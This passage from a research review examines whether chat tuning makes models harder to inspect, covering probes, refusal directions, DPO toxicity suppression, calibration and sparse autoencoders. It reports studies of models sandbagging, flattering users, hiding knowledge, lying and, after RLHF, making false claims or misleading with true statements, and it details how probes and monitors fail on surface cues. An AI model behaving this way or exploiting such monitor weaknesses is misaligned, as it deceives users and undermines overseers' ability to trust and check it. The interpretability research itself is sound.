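The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one, and the second is small when the probe strongly favors one answer. Sadiekh and colleagues applied the method to pairs of harmful and safe statements, such as a claim that a group of people is inferior and its negation. They then calculated the probability that the probe would accept both statements in a pair or reject both. If the probe gives "Yes" a probability of 0.92 after the safe statement and 0.14 after the harmful one, this contradiction score is 0.92 × 0.14 + 0.08 × 0.86, or about 0.20.

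Among the larger models, the tuned group had more accurate probes and lower contradiction scores than the base group. But the results pool many layers from Llama and Gemma models, and the tuned group includes Llama Guard, which Meta built to recognise harmful content and which may account for much of the gap.

Taken together, the results for harm lean towards tuned models being slightly easier to probe. None of them shows a large loss.

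### What the probes pick up

A probe that still works after tuning is of limited value if it only detects particular words. Researchers usually check for this by training a second classifier on the text alone and measuring how much the activations add. Tsatsos's best text classifier, which used short sequences of letters, reached an AUC of 0.728 on XSTest, compared with 0.878 to 0.931 for the base models' probes. On OR-Bench, the text classifier scored 0.640 and the probes 0.669 to 0.840, so the probes' advantage fell to between 0.03 and 0.20. The 0.03 advantage, for Llama-3.1-8B, is within the margin of error. The probes also flagged about a third of the benign prompts that merely sound dangerous, so they must be partly detecting the appearance of harm.

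Wang and colleagues found that a simple word-count classifier performed almost as well as their probes on most datasets. They then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt but keep its structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes classified 63 to 92 percent of these harmless prompts as harmful. When GPT-4o reworded the same prompts to remove the typical phrasing of an attack, the probes classified 83 to 100 percent of them correctly. When asked directly whether the original prompts were harmful, the chat models answered correctly at least 96 percent of the time. So the models could tell harmful prompts from benign ones, but the fitted probes relied on surface features such as phrasing.

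The problem is worse for probes that monitor behaviour, because a model's own text often reveals the behaviour. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* (2026) tests probes for deliberate underperformance ("sandbagging"), flattery of the user's opinions, and bias. Filtering out the tokens that mentioned the behaviour, such as a system prompt asking for it or reasoning that describes it, lowered AUC by 0.08 to 0.38. The researchers also trained models to show the behaviour without putting it into words. On these models, the probes scored 0.58 for bias and 0.51 for sandbagging, compared with 0.74 and 0.89 in the unfiltered tests, where 0.5 is chance.

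How much word cues distort a comparison between base and chat models depends on who wrote the text. Tsatsos and Du and colleagues gave every version of a model the same prompts, so a text-only classifier would score the same for all of them. Word cues can still inflate every score, and can hide a difference between models by pushing all the probes towards a perfect score, but the text itself doesn't favour one model. If each model writes its own answers, the text can favour the chat model, because a refusal that opens with an apology and explains why it won't help gives the probe a strong cue that a base model's rambling answer lacks.

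### Is the comparison fair?

Tsatsos left out the chat template, the markers that normally surround each turn of a conversation, so that every model in a family received the same tokens. This isolates the effect of the changed weights. But chat models are rarely used without the template, and a probe that transfers well on bare prompts could do worse with it.

A truth probe fitted on one prompt format may not work on another. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) fitted truth probes on the same statements with and without an instruction to judge whether they were correct. For simple factual statements, the two directions were almost at right angles in the early and middle layers, and accuracy fell sharply at some layers when a probe fitted on one format was tested on the other. Changing the wording of the instruction made little difference to the direction. One sentence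 in the prompt therefore appears able to turn a truth direction further than post-training turned the safety direction in Tsatsos's study, though the angles are not strictly comparable because Tsatsos's come from averages rather than fitted weights.

For the same reason, it matters whether Du and colleagues put worked examples before each statement when they computed the truth direction. They report four in their main text and zero in their appendix. Examples show a base model what the task is, and a chat model may need them less.

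The choice of token also affects comparisons between base and chat models. With a template, the natural place to probe a chat model is the marker that opens its turn, just before it answers. A base model has seen this marker rarely or never in training, so probing both models there puts the base model at a disadvantage. If the base model is probed at the last ordinary word instead, the positions differ, and a better score for the chat model may only mean that tuning taught it to collect information at the marker. Even a shift of one token can change the result. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) used probes to predict whether Mistral-7B-Instruct had made a mistake. On a test of which person a pronoun refers to, they scored 0.92 at the last token of the answer and 0.88 at the next one. That gap of 0.04 is as large as most of the differences between base and chat models reported here.

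A fairer experiment would run both models with and without the template and report results at several positions for each. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (Alpman and Altun, 2026) at least shows that probes can transfer between models when templates are used. The study ran six chat models from four families, each with its own template, and took the activation at the last token. It used 600 neutral sentences to fit a rotation from one model's activation space to another's. Probes transferred this way kept 94 to 99.5 percent of their advantage over guessing on tasks such as spotting unsafe prompts. However, the study included no base models, and its probes were helped by the fitted rotation, which Tsatsos's probes did not have.

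Finally, tuning can change which other properties correlate with truth. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) point out that post-training rewards honest answers, which tends to raise the probability the model assigns to true statements. A probe that tracks probability would then look like a better truth probe on the chat model, even if the model represented truth no more clearly. To separate truth from these other properties, they built tests in which the false answer is more probable or is the one that follows instructions. In one, the model must put its answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe must score "(13)", which is correct, above "[11]", which is wrong but follows the instruction. All eight published probes they examined failed at least one of these tests. They used only chat models, so it remains unclear how much of the apparent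 gain in Du and colleagues' Instruct model comes from probability.

### Deception probes

Few studies directly compare deception detection in base and chat models. The standard study, *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) used the same model and the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, and von Klinski and colleagues tested three chat models. *Did you lie?* (2026) trained new detectors for every model, including every fine-tuned variant, so its results cannot show whether a detector trained before fine-tuning still works afterwards.

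The gap exists because lies are harder to label in a base model. To label a statement as a lie, researchers need to know what the model believes, which they usually infer from what it says consistently when it has no reason to lie. A chat model's default assistant character can supply such answers, but a base model has no default character and may write as a liar in one passage and an honest expert in the next.

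Deception also depends on the model's behavior, which makes probe transfer harder to define. Alpman and Altun found this problem with sycophancy, where each label records whether a particular model will drop its answer to agree with the user. Logistic probes scored 0.82 on the model they were trained on and 0.62 on another; difference-in-means probes fell less, from 0.78 to 0.71. Part of the drop arose because the models gave in on different prompts, so a probe could be right about its original model and wrong about the new one. A base model and its chat version could also behave differently on the same prompts.

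Some studies come closer by comparing a model before and after extra fine-tuning. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports that, in five models, fine-tuning on wrong answers raised the AUC of newly fitted honesty probes by 0.162 to 0.275. The best scores before fine-tuning were between 0.725 and 0.838. The probes may have detected traces of the fine-tuning itself, so this large gain may not mean that the models became easier to read. Fine-tuning on wrong answers is also very different from ordinary instruction tuning, which aims at good answers.

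Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, used a control that would suit comparisons between base and chat models. They took chat models that other researchers had fine-tuned to hide the user's gender, and ran the resulting transcripts through each model with and without the fine-tuning. A detector that separates lies from honest answers in both cases may be responding to the text, but one that does so only with the fine-tuning must be responding to something in the fine-tuned model's state. Their detector for hidden knowledge beat random directions by a few hundredths on the Llama version and failed on the Mistral one.

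The same study shows that a lie detector can score well from wording alone. In one dataset, chat models deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions. For Llama, checking only whether a reply denies knowledge separated lies from honest replies with an AUC of 0.916. Al Zami and colleagues then kept only the replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer.", of which 78 were lies and 112 were honest. On these replies, the directions they had derived from deceptive and honest role-play did no better than random directions.

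A fixed probe can also lose accuracy because tuning has changed what the model treats as true. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, trained chat models on synthetic documents about invented companies and people, then applied truth probes fitted before that training. The AUC for telling real things from fictional ones fell from 0.84 to 0.65 in Qwen3-14B, but only to 0.82 in Llama-3.3-70B. The training had also raised the probability Qwen3-14B gave for Harry Potter being real from 1 percent to 55 percent. Some of the probe's apparent errors may therefore have correctly reflected that the model had come to treat fiction as fact.

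## Does a chat model still represent what it is trained not to say?

A base model has to keep track of truth and harm to predict text well, so post-training may do little to change how it represents them. Developers deliberately train models to refuse requests and avoid toxic language, so the internal changes should be larger for those behaviours.

For these behaviours, the meaning of "harder to inspect" matters. If a model's output becomes a poorer guide to its activations, there is more reason to rely on internal tools, but there is less reason to trust those tools if the activations themselves become harder to read.

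### The direction for refusal

For each model, Du and colleagues computed a difference-in-means direction for refusal at every layer and token position, and kept the one with the strongest effect on refusals. They added this direction to the model's activations while it answered 100 harmless prompts, and counted the replies that opened with a phrase such as "I can't" or "I am sorry". Without the added direction, at most 1 percent of replies opened this way. The table gives the percentages for Llama-3.1-8B with the direction added.

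| Direction taken from | Added to base model | Added to SFT model | Added to Instruct model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 59 | 85 | 8 |
| SFT model | – | 100 | 98 |
| Instruct model | – | – | 100 |

The base model's direction had very low cosine similarity to both others. It barely worked in the Instruct model but worked well in the SFT model, so low similarity alone doesn't predict that a direction will fail. Du and colleagues suggest that the SFT model was easier to get to refuse, and that the DPO stage of Instruct's training may have reduced this tendency. Their comparison can't test that, because the SFT model comes from a separate project, Tülu 3, which fine-tuned the Llama base model on its own data, and is not an earlier version of the Instruct model.

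The direction also transferred poorly in other model families. In the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, the base model's direction produced refusal in 9 percent of cases and the chat model's own direction in 75 percent. In Qwen1.5-0.5B, the figures were 27 and 68 percent.

Some of the mismatch in Llama may come from the measurement. The search selected the fourth token from the end in the base model, the second from the end in the SFT model and the last in the Instruct model. The base model also received a plain "User" and "Assistant" layout instead of a chat template. In Gemma and Qwen, though, the search selected the same layer and the last token in both versions, and the base direction still transferred badly. The researchers added each direction at its original length, so if the base vector was shorter, it would have had a weaker effect.

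These results seem to conflict with Tsatsos's, in which probes for harmful requests carried over well. The most likely explanation is that the refusal direction captures different things in the two models. The Llama base model refused only 21 percent of harmful requests, so the difference between its averages mostly reflects what the requests are about. The Instruct model refused 98 percent, so its difference includes both the recognition of harm and whatever leads the model to decline. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) cites studies that found separate representations for recognizing harm and for declining.

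On this reading, the old tool failed, but refusal did not become harder to find. The Instruct model's own direction caused refusal every time, while the base model's own direction caused it 59 percent of the time in the base model. However, a model trained to refuse is presumably also easier to push into refusing.

### Different training, different refusal directions

Nguyen and colleagues compared three training methods on the same starting models, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3-8B. The methods were ordinary SFT, SFT on answers that first reason about whether the request is safe, and ORPO, a preference method that learns from chosen and rejected answers without a reference model. After fine-tuning, they computed a refusal direction at every layer from 256 pairs of prompts and compared the directions by cosine similarity.

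Each method moved the direction away from the base model's and from those of the other two methods. In all three model families, the SFT and ORPO directions were closer to each other than either was to the reasoning version's, but in the later layers of Gemma their cosine similarity fell from 0.8 to 0.72 (angles of 37 and 44 degrees). When the researchers resampled the prompts, the directions for Gemma kept a similarity above 0.9, so the choice of prompts doesn't explain a gap that large.

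The training methods also differed in which layers separated harmful from harmless prompts most, relative to the length of the activations. In Llama and Qwen, this separation peaked somewhere between layers 22 and 30 after SFT and ORPO. After training on reasoning, it rose gradually through the network. The best layer for monitoring an SFT model could therefore be a poor one for monitoring a reasoning model, even if both had learned to refuse from similar data.

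This comparison has fewer confounds than most, but some remain. ORPO needs pairs of answers, so the ORPO runs used a different set of 11,179 prompts, while the SFT runs used 20,000. The direction comes from the prompt, but the reasoning versions of Gemma and Qwen write out their reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning may determine whether they refuse. The Qwen starting point may not be a true base model, since Nguyen and colleagues describe it as a reasoning model whose thinking mode they had to switch on or off.

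A more basic problem is that a difference in means yields only one direction. Nguyen and colleagues point to evidence that refusal occupies a cone containing several independent directions. Models trained by two different methods could share much of that cone and still yield different difference-in-means directions. The angle between those directions would then exaggerate how differently the models work.

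### Answers that a chat model declines to give

When a chat model declines a question, its activations may still carry the answer it would have given. Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, tested this with questions that chat models often decline, such as the average IQ of a country or the rate of substance abuse in an occupation. They gave three chat models the neutral text "This document describes" followed by the name of the country or occupation, and recorded the activation at the last token. They then trained a probe to predict from this activation the number that the same model gave when a different prompt got it to answer.

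Because y is a number and not a label, the probe is a linear regression. It chooses the weights w that minimise

Σ (y − w·x)² + λ‖w‖²

The second term keeps the weights small, so that the probe can't simply memorise the answers for 200 or so countries.

For the IQ of countries, the correlation between the probe's predictions and the tested models' answers exceeded 0.8, which means the probe accounted for more than 64 percent of the variation in the answers. For occupations, correlations were around 0.7 for most properties in Gemma 2 9B, with a few above 0.9. They were lower in Gemma 2 2B and Yi 6B, though still often about 0.6. All these figures are for the best layer, so they are somewhat higher than they would be for a layer chosen in advance.

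Shrivastava and Holtzman also trained probes on the base models, using the base models' own answers, and applied them unchanged to the chat models. On many properties, these probes worked about as well as probes trained on the chat models, especially for countries. They did much worse for political figures and invented names, but in many of those cases the probe trained on the chat model also did badly, so there was little to transfer.

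The probes recover a model's answers, which may be false. Many of the questions have no reliable answer, and Shrivastava and Holtzman say they don't endorse any of the values. A high correlation also doesn't show that the model has stored an opinion about each country's IQ. If the activations encode a country's wealth and region, a weighted sum of the two might predict the answer well enough. There is also some evidence that the models form part of the answer only when asked. With one of the two kinds of prompt used to get answers, correlations usually rose by more than 0.1 when the researchers took the activations from that prompt instead of the neutral sentence.

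To find out whether this information affects anything else, they had the models compare up to 15,000 pairs, asking for example which of two occupations ranks higher on some property. They turned the results into a score s for each item with the Bradley–Terry model, which sets

P(A ranks above B) = e^(s_A) / (e^(s_A) + e^(s_B))

The rank correlation between these scores and the probe's predictions was above 0.7 for the IQ of people in an occupation and for the occupation's share of women. Shrivastava and Holtzman conclude that the models actively use the information, but the correlation supports only the weaker claim that the same associations appear in the scores and the predictions. Steering along the probe's direction would better test whether the models use the information.

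### Toxic language after DPO

The idea that preference training bypasses an ability without deleting it comes largely from Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*. They mainly studied GPT-2 Medium, a small, old base model, and added Llama 2 7B in the published version.

Besides attention, every layer of a transformer contains a block of neurons called an MLP. In GPT-2, its output is a sum with one term per neuron:

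MLP(x) = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + …, where mᵢ = σ(x·kᵢ)

Each neuron has two fixed vectors. The input vector k determines which activations x make the neuron fire, and the neuron then adds the output vector v to the residual stream. The function σ lets large positive values through and squashes negative ones, so m measures how strongly the neuron fires.

Lee and colleagues fitted a probe to classify web comments as toxic or not, and it was 94 percent accurate. They looked for neurons whose output vectors pointed the same way as the probe. Many of these vectors made swear words or insults more likely. Subtracting one of them from the activations at the last layer lowered the average toxicity of the model's text from 0.453 to 0.305 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the vectors influence what the model writes.

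Next, the researchers trained the model with DPO on pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations, and toxicity fell to 0.208. The weights hardly changed, with every parameter, including the k and v vectors of the toxic neurons, keeping a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its old value. But many tiny adjustments across the network shifted the activation reaching those neurons away from their input vectors k, so the neurons fired less. Lee and colleagues also returned the model to its earlier behaviour, which is good evidence that it had kept the ability to produce toxic text.

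Inspecting the weights would show the same toxic vectors before and after DPO, while monitoring the neurons would show them firing less afterward. The drop in firing accurately reflects the less toxic text. The output is misleading only if it is taken as evidence of what the model could still produce.

Later work confirms that the ability survives but corrects the explanation of how DPO suppresses it. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, with Lee as a co-author, tested how much the toxic neurons contribute. They set the 256 neurons closest to a toxicity probe to their average post-DPO strength and left the rest of the base model alone. In GPT-2 Medium, this lowered toxicity from 0.545 to 0.465, while full DPO lowered it to 0.210. The toxic neurons therefore explain

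(0.545 − 0.465) / (0.545 − 0.210) = 24 percent

of the effect. The share was 17 percent in Mistral 7B, 3 percent in Llama-3.1-8B and 2.5 percent in Gemma 2 2B.

Most of the effect came from small changes in neurons throughout the network. Some neurons that push towards toxicity fired a little less, and some that push against it fired a little more. In each model, between 52 and 58 percent of neurons moved the text away from toxicity, and the rest moved it towards toxicity. When Yang and colleagues copied over only the first group's post-DPO strengths, toxicity fell by about as much as with DPO, or more. That result is less informative than the finding that the toxic neurons explain so little, because the test was fairly easy to pass: they had selected those neurons for moving in the right direction, and in Llama there were almost 240,000 of them.

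Someone inspecting only a short list of neurons would therefore miss most of what DPO did, at least in the larger models, but a direction in the activations still summarises it quite well. Yang and colleagues used the toxicity probe to decide which neurons to turn up or down slightly, and reproduced the drop in toxicity without any training.

Both studies trained base models to avoid toxic text, using pairs of continuations made for the purpose. A chat model has usually also been through supervised fine-tuning, which changes the weights much more, so neither study shows that everything a base model could do survives in a typical chat model. Jain and colleagues' "wrapper" experiments also suggest that capabilities survive fine-tuning, but they used synthetic tasks.

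### Confidence

Output probabilities are an easy way to look beyond a model's wording. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that, for example, answers it gives with a probability of 70 percent are right 70 percent of the time. Tuning often damages calibration.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped them by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as the same answer. They took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence and compared this with how often that group was right. Over 650 experiments on trivia and mathematics, with models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, nearly all the base models were well calibrated as long as they answered without reasoning first. Many of the chat models were not, and those were usually overconfident.

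The training objective offers an explanation. Suppose a model puts 70 percent on answers that are right 60 percent of the time. Its average next-token loss on those questions, if we treat each answer as a single choice between right and wrong, is

−(0.6 log 0.7 + 0.4 log 0.3) = 0.696

If it put 60 percent on them, the loss would be 0.673. Pretraining pushes the model towards the lower loss, and so towards accurate probabilities, provided it can tell in advance how likely it is to give each answer. SFT uses the same kind of loss. If training instead gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one, the best policy is to always give the most likely answer, which results in 100 percent confidence with 60 percent accuracy. DPO has a different objective, but it also lacks a term that punishes overconfidence.

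Nakkiran and colleagues compared the base version of Mistral 7B with Zephyr checkpoints made from it by SFT and then DPO. Consistent with the theory, the DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, and the base and SFT models were better calibrated. But tuning isn't the only cause of poor calibration, since base models became underconfident on mathematics when they reasoned before answering.

The format of a conversation also affects how confident a chat model appears. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites evidence that tuned models are much more confident in an answer when it appears as their own than when the user supplies it. In *Mapping from Meaning* (2025), rewording a question accounted for a larger share of the variation in answers from the chat version of Llama 2 than from the base version. A single probability from a chat model may therefore reflect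 the prompt as much as the question.

Du and colleagues looked inside the models for a cause. Some neurons in the last layer, called entropy neurons, make all the output probabilities more even or more extreme without changing which token comes first. To find them, the researchers calculated for each neuron

Var over tokens t of (u_t·v) / (‖u_t‖ ‖v‖)

where v is the neuron's output vector and u_t is the vector that the model uses to score token t. A low variance means that the neuron favours no token over the others. From the quarter of neurons with the largest output vectors, they picked the ten with the lowest variance. In five comparisons across Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, the base and tuned models had eight to ten of these neurons in common.

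Du and colleagues' evidence doesn't fully support their conclusion that entropy neurons can't explain the change in confidence. They compared the neurons' fixed output vectors but did not measure how strongly the neurons fire. The toxic neurons in GPT-2 also had nearly identical vectors before and after DPO, yet they fired much less afterward. So the mechanism that regulates confidence appears to be in the same place, but tuning may have changed how the model uses it. Tuning clearly makes the output a worse guide to the model's confidence, and nobody has yet shown whether a probe on the activations would do better.

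### Belief and claim after RLHF

The output can also differ from what the model itself treats as true. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Machine Bullshit* with a simulated shopping assistant. The user wants a product with a certain feature. In some cases the assistant has information that the cheapest product has the feature, in others that it doesn't, and in others it has no information either way. A second language model reads the assistant's reply and records what the assistant claimed.

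Before RLHF, Llama-3-8B claimed that the product had the feature in 11.8 percent of cases where its information contradicted this, and in 20.9 percent of cases where it had no information. After RLHF for immediate user satisfaction, these rates rose to 67.9 and 84.5 percent.

These numbers alone could mean that RLHF had confused the model about the products. To check, Liang and colleagues asked it a multiple-choice question about the feature and took the probability p of its answer as its belief. They compared this with the claim y, which is 1 for "true" and 0 for "false", and defined an index of indifference to truth:

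index = 1 − |r(p, y)|

where r is the correlation between belief and claim. Suppose the beliefs about four statements are 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. If the model claims that the first two are true and the others false, r is 0.99 and the index is 0.01. If it also claims that the third is true, r falls to 0.65 and the index rises to 0.35, even though the beliefs are exactly the same. A model that systematically claimed the opposite of its beliefs would score close to 0, because it would still be keeping track of the truth.

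RLHF raised the index by 0.285 (95 percent interval 0.216 to 0.355). Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become uncommitted to reporting the truth, more than confused about it. If so, the model's claims became a much poorer guide to its internal state, but that state may not have become any harder to read.

The weak point is that belief is measured from an output, the probability of the first token of an answer, and preference training can distort such probabilities. Shifting or stretching all the probabilities by the same amount would not affect a correlation, but RLHF may have changed them less evenly. A probe for the product feature, fitted separately before and after RLHF, would be a more direct test. This RLHF was also designed around short-term satisfaction in one kind of task, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about ordinary chat models.

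Even a good truth probe could miss some of what changed. After RLHF, the assistant used true statements to mislead much more often, which the study calls paltering. In one of the study's examples, an investment assistant mentions a fund's strong past returns but leaves out the high risk. A probe that scores each sentence for truth would probably not flag that reply, because every sentence in it is true.

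## Do sparse autoencoders find readable features in chat models?

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) might reveal changes in a chat model that a truth probe misses, but only if people can tell what the SAE's features stand for. The most common measures of SAE quality don't test whether people can do this.

### How researchers grade an SAE

The most basic measure is how well the SAE rebuilds activations. Researchers often report the fraction of variance unexplained,

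FVU = average of ‖x − x̂‖² / average of ‖x − x̄‖²

where x is an activation, x̂ the SAE's reconstruction and x̄ the average activation. A perfect SAE scores 0, and one that always outputs the average scores 1.

A small error can still do damage if it affects something the model relies on. To check, researchers run the model with x̂ in place of x at one layer and see how much worse it predicts the next token. They usually report

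loss recovered = (L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_model)

where L_model is the model's normal loss, L_SAE is the loss with the reconstruction, and L_zero is the loss when zeros replace the activation. Zeros wreck the model's predictions, so even a mediocre SAE recovers most of the loss. Both measures also improve when the SAE uses more features per token, and for that reason researchers report the average number of active features alongside them.

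None of these numbers measures readability. A dictionary could have two features for each of the 4,096 numbers in an activation, one for positive values and one for negative. It would rebuild every activation perfectly and recover all the loss, but it would be exactly as hard to read as the raw activation. Allowing only a few active features rules out this dictionary and makes the list of features easier to read, but the features on it can still be meaningless.

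To test readability, researchers check whether a description of a feature predicts when it fires. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) sets out the procedure in SAEBench, a suite of SAE tests:

1. For each feature, a program collects 21-token windows of text: 12 where the feature fires most strongly, 7 where it fires less strongly, and 10 chosen at random.
2. A language model reads 15 of the windows in which the feature fires, with the firing tokens in brackets, and writes a short description.
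3. The model then gets the description and the remaining 14 windows in random order. The feature fires in 4 of them and the other 10 are random. The model predicts which ones make the feature fire.

If the score is the share of correct predictions, a judge that always answered "none" would get about 10 of 14 right, or 71 percent, so a score of 0.75 is only slightly better than that.

The scores are also unstable. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) varied the texts, the random draw of examples, the model that writes the descriptions, and the wording of the descriptions, for three sizes of SAE on each of two models. These choices affected the scores more than the SAEs did. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports that such scores barely differ between SAE designs and are lower in later layers. A fair comparison of a base model with its chat version would have to keep all of these factors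 constant.

### Base-model SAEs on chat models

Researchers first tested in 2024 whether SAEs trained on base models also work on chat models. They trained one SAE on the base version of Mistral 7B and one on the chat version, using the same ordinary text. The chat model's loss was normally 1.70, and it rose to 10.37 when the activations that the SAEs reconstruct were replaced with zeros. Using the base SAE's reconstruction instead avoided 98.85 percent of that increase, and using the chat SAE's avoided 99.01 percent, which left losses of about 1.80 and 1.79. The base SAE was almost as good as the chat SAE, but both were less faithful than "99 percent" suggests, because a rise of 0.1 in loss means that the model gives the actual next token about 10 percent less probability on average.

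The transfer failed on Gemma v1 2B, whose weights had changed unusually much in tuning. It also failed on activations with very large norms, which made up less than 1 percent of the total and occurred mostly at text-start markers and line breaks. The researchers left these out of the Mistral figures. Although they are few, the omission matters for a chat model because its template contains markers and often line breaks. Training the Mistral SAE on another 5 million tokens repaired it, compared with 800 million for a new one, but nobody checked whether the repaired features were as readable.

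Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, ran a larger test on six pairs of models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. They trained SAEs with 65,536 features on the base models, using two billion tokens of ordinary text. Switching to chat logs while keeping the base model raised the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) by about 5 percent (presumably percentage points). Switching to the chat model as well added 2 to 3 percent. Most of the total increase of 7 to 8 percent therefore comes from the change in text rather than the tuning. In Qwen2.5, neither switch made much difference, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to the conversations in its pretraining data.

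They also trained new SAEs on the chat models, using chat logs. On chat activations, the base SAEs did about 9 percent worse than the new ones. The base SAEs had lost only 7 to 8 percent when applied to the chat models, so the new SAEs must have reconstructed chat activations slightly better than the base SAEs reconstructed base activations, with a quarter of the training data. The averages are rough, and chat logs may be easier to reconstruct, but by this measure tuned activations are no harder for an SAE to capture than base ones.

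### Good reconstruction with different features

An SAE can rebuild two activations equally well and use different features for each. Galichin and colleagues ran the same text through both versions of each model and picked the tokens where the two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, roughly 13 to 17 percent of the total. For each token, they calculated

overlap = number of features active in both / number active in either

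and got values from 0.1 to 0.5. Their SAEs use 100 features per token, so an overlap of 0.1 means that the two versions share about 18 of the 100, and 0.5 means about 67. Yet the SAE's error on the chat activation was only 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared distance between the chat and base activations, so it did capture much of what had changed.

Galichin and colleagues call this feature drift. They argue that tuning mostly reuses the base model's features but makes them fire in different contexts. The evidence from overlap is weaker than it seems, because they selected the tokens where the activations differed most, which guaranteed some difference in features. It would help to know how much the features of two equally distant activations overlap within a single model.

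Their refusal experiment on Gemma 2 2B is more convincing. They looked for the base SAE's features that fire more on harmful than on harmless requests, once in the base model and once in the chat model. Only 5 of the top 64 were the same. They then combined each set of 64 to approximate the chat model's refusal direction as closely as possible:

| Features chosen from | Cosine similarity to the refusal direction | Safe responses to harmful requests after removal | Refusals of harmless requests after addition |
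|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.34 | about 70% | under 5% |
| Chat model | 0.51 | about 10% | about 50% |

Nearly all responses to harmful requests were safe before the removal. The old dictionary therefore contained features that control refusal in the chat model, but researchers who searched for them in the base model would have picked mostly the wrong ones. Part of this mismatch may arise because the two searches used different tokens, since the base model has no chat template. A cosine of 0.51 also leaves about three quarters of the direction's squared length unexplained, so the experiment can't rule out that tuning added something new. Crosscoders address that question.

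Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, tracked the drift during training. Chopra started with Gemma 3 1B IT, which the paper calls the base model although it was already a chat model, fine-tuned copies of it on four narrow tasks, and passed their activations through SAEs trained on the original. The table gives the cosine similarity to the original, first for the raw activations and then for the lists of feature strengths, after 2,000 training examples (50 for tool calls).

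| Task | Activations, layer 7 | Features, layer 7 | Activations, layer 22 | Features, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| School maths | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Harmful requests | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Tool calls | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

The features at layer 22 diverged throughout training. For logical inference, their similarity had fallen to 0.740 after 400 examples, 0.637 after 1,200 and 0.557 after 2,000. Over the same period, the similarity of the raw activations fell only from 0.971 to 0.960.

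The raw cosine similarity can stay this high when much of an activation is the same for every text. Suppose each activation is the sum of a fixed vector of length 10 and a perpendicular part of length 2 that depends on the text. If fine-tuning turns the smaller part by 90 degrees and leaves the fixed vector unchanged, the cosine similarity between the old and new activations is 100/104, or 0.96, even though the similarity between the old and new text-dependent parts is 0. An SAE's constant offset can account for the fixed vector, so its features mainly describe the part that turned.

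Thresholds magnify small changes too. In Chopra's SAEs, a feature counts as zero until its strength passes a learned threshold. With a threshold of 1, a drop in strength from 1.05 to 0.95 sets the feature to zero.

Some of the divergence may mean very little. If two features point in nearly the same direction, with a cosine of 0.95, and tuning shifts all the activity from one to the other, the similarity of the feature lists falls to 0 while the rebuilt activation barely changes direction. Both features might fit the same label. Larger dictionaries should contain more of these near-duplicates, but Chopra found the divergence with dictionaries of about 16,000, 65,000 and 262,000 features, so near-duplicates are unlikely to explain all of it.

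Drift is a practical problem because the feature labels come from the original model. For example, a feature that fires on rude letters might be labeled "insults". After tuning, it might also fire on polite requests that the chat model is about to decline. The SAE would still reconstruct the activations as well as before, and its quality measures would look fine, but anyone relying on the label would misunderstand what the model is doing. Testing the old label against the chat model's activations would reveal the error and take far less compute than training a new SAE.

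Chopra's own interpretation depends on old feature labels. To describe what fine-tuning had disrupted, Chopra looked up existing descriptions of the affected features and had GPT-5.4-mini sort them into categories. In every task, some of these features seemed unrelated to the training. Chopra takes this as a sign that fine-tuning has side effects. That is plausible, but a feature may also seem unrelated because its label is wrong.

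### Were the SAEs trained on the wrong text?

Researchers usually train SAEs on text prepared like pretraining data, joined end to end and cut into blocks of equal length. If a block contains several conversations, tokens in one can attend to unrelated text in another. In *Breaking the Block*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) argue that this does little harm in base models but obscures the link between instruction and response in chat models. Their method, FAST, feeds the model one conversation at a time, with its chat template.

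The study compared three ways of training sparse autoencoders on chat models, using 41 million tokens for each. GPT-4o scored each feature from 1 to 5 based on the five texts that activated it most strongly. Features that scored 4 or 5 were considered high quality, meaning they had a clear pattern with at most two exceptions. The table also compares reconstruction error on template markers, scaled so that FAST's error is 1.

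| SAE training text | High-quality features, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Relative error on template markers, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining-style text in blocks | 7.0% | 23 |
| Conversations in blocks | 10.2% | 1.8 |
| Whole conversations (FAST) | 21.1% | 1 |

Simply using conversations produced nearly all of the improvement for the template markers, while keeping the conversations whole made the bigger difference for readability. On Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, 23.5 percent of FAST's features were high-quality, compared with less than 11 percent for the other two methods.

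Better reconstruction doesn't explain the gain in readability. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, one type of FAST SAE had only about 2 percent less reconstruction error over all tokens than the same type trained on conversations in blocks, yet the share of high-quality features in that model doubled. An SAE chosen by reconstruction error alone could easily be the less readable one.

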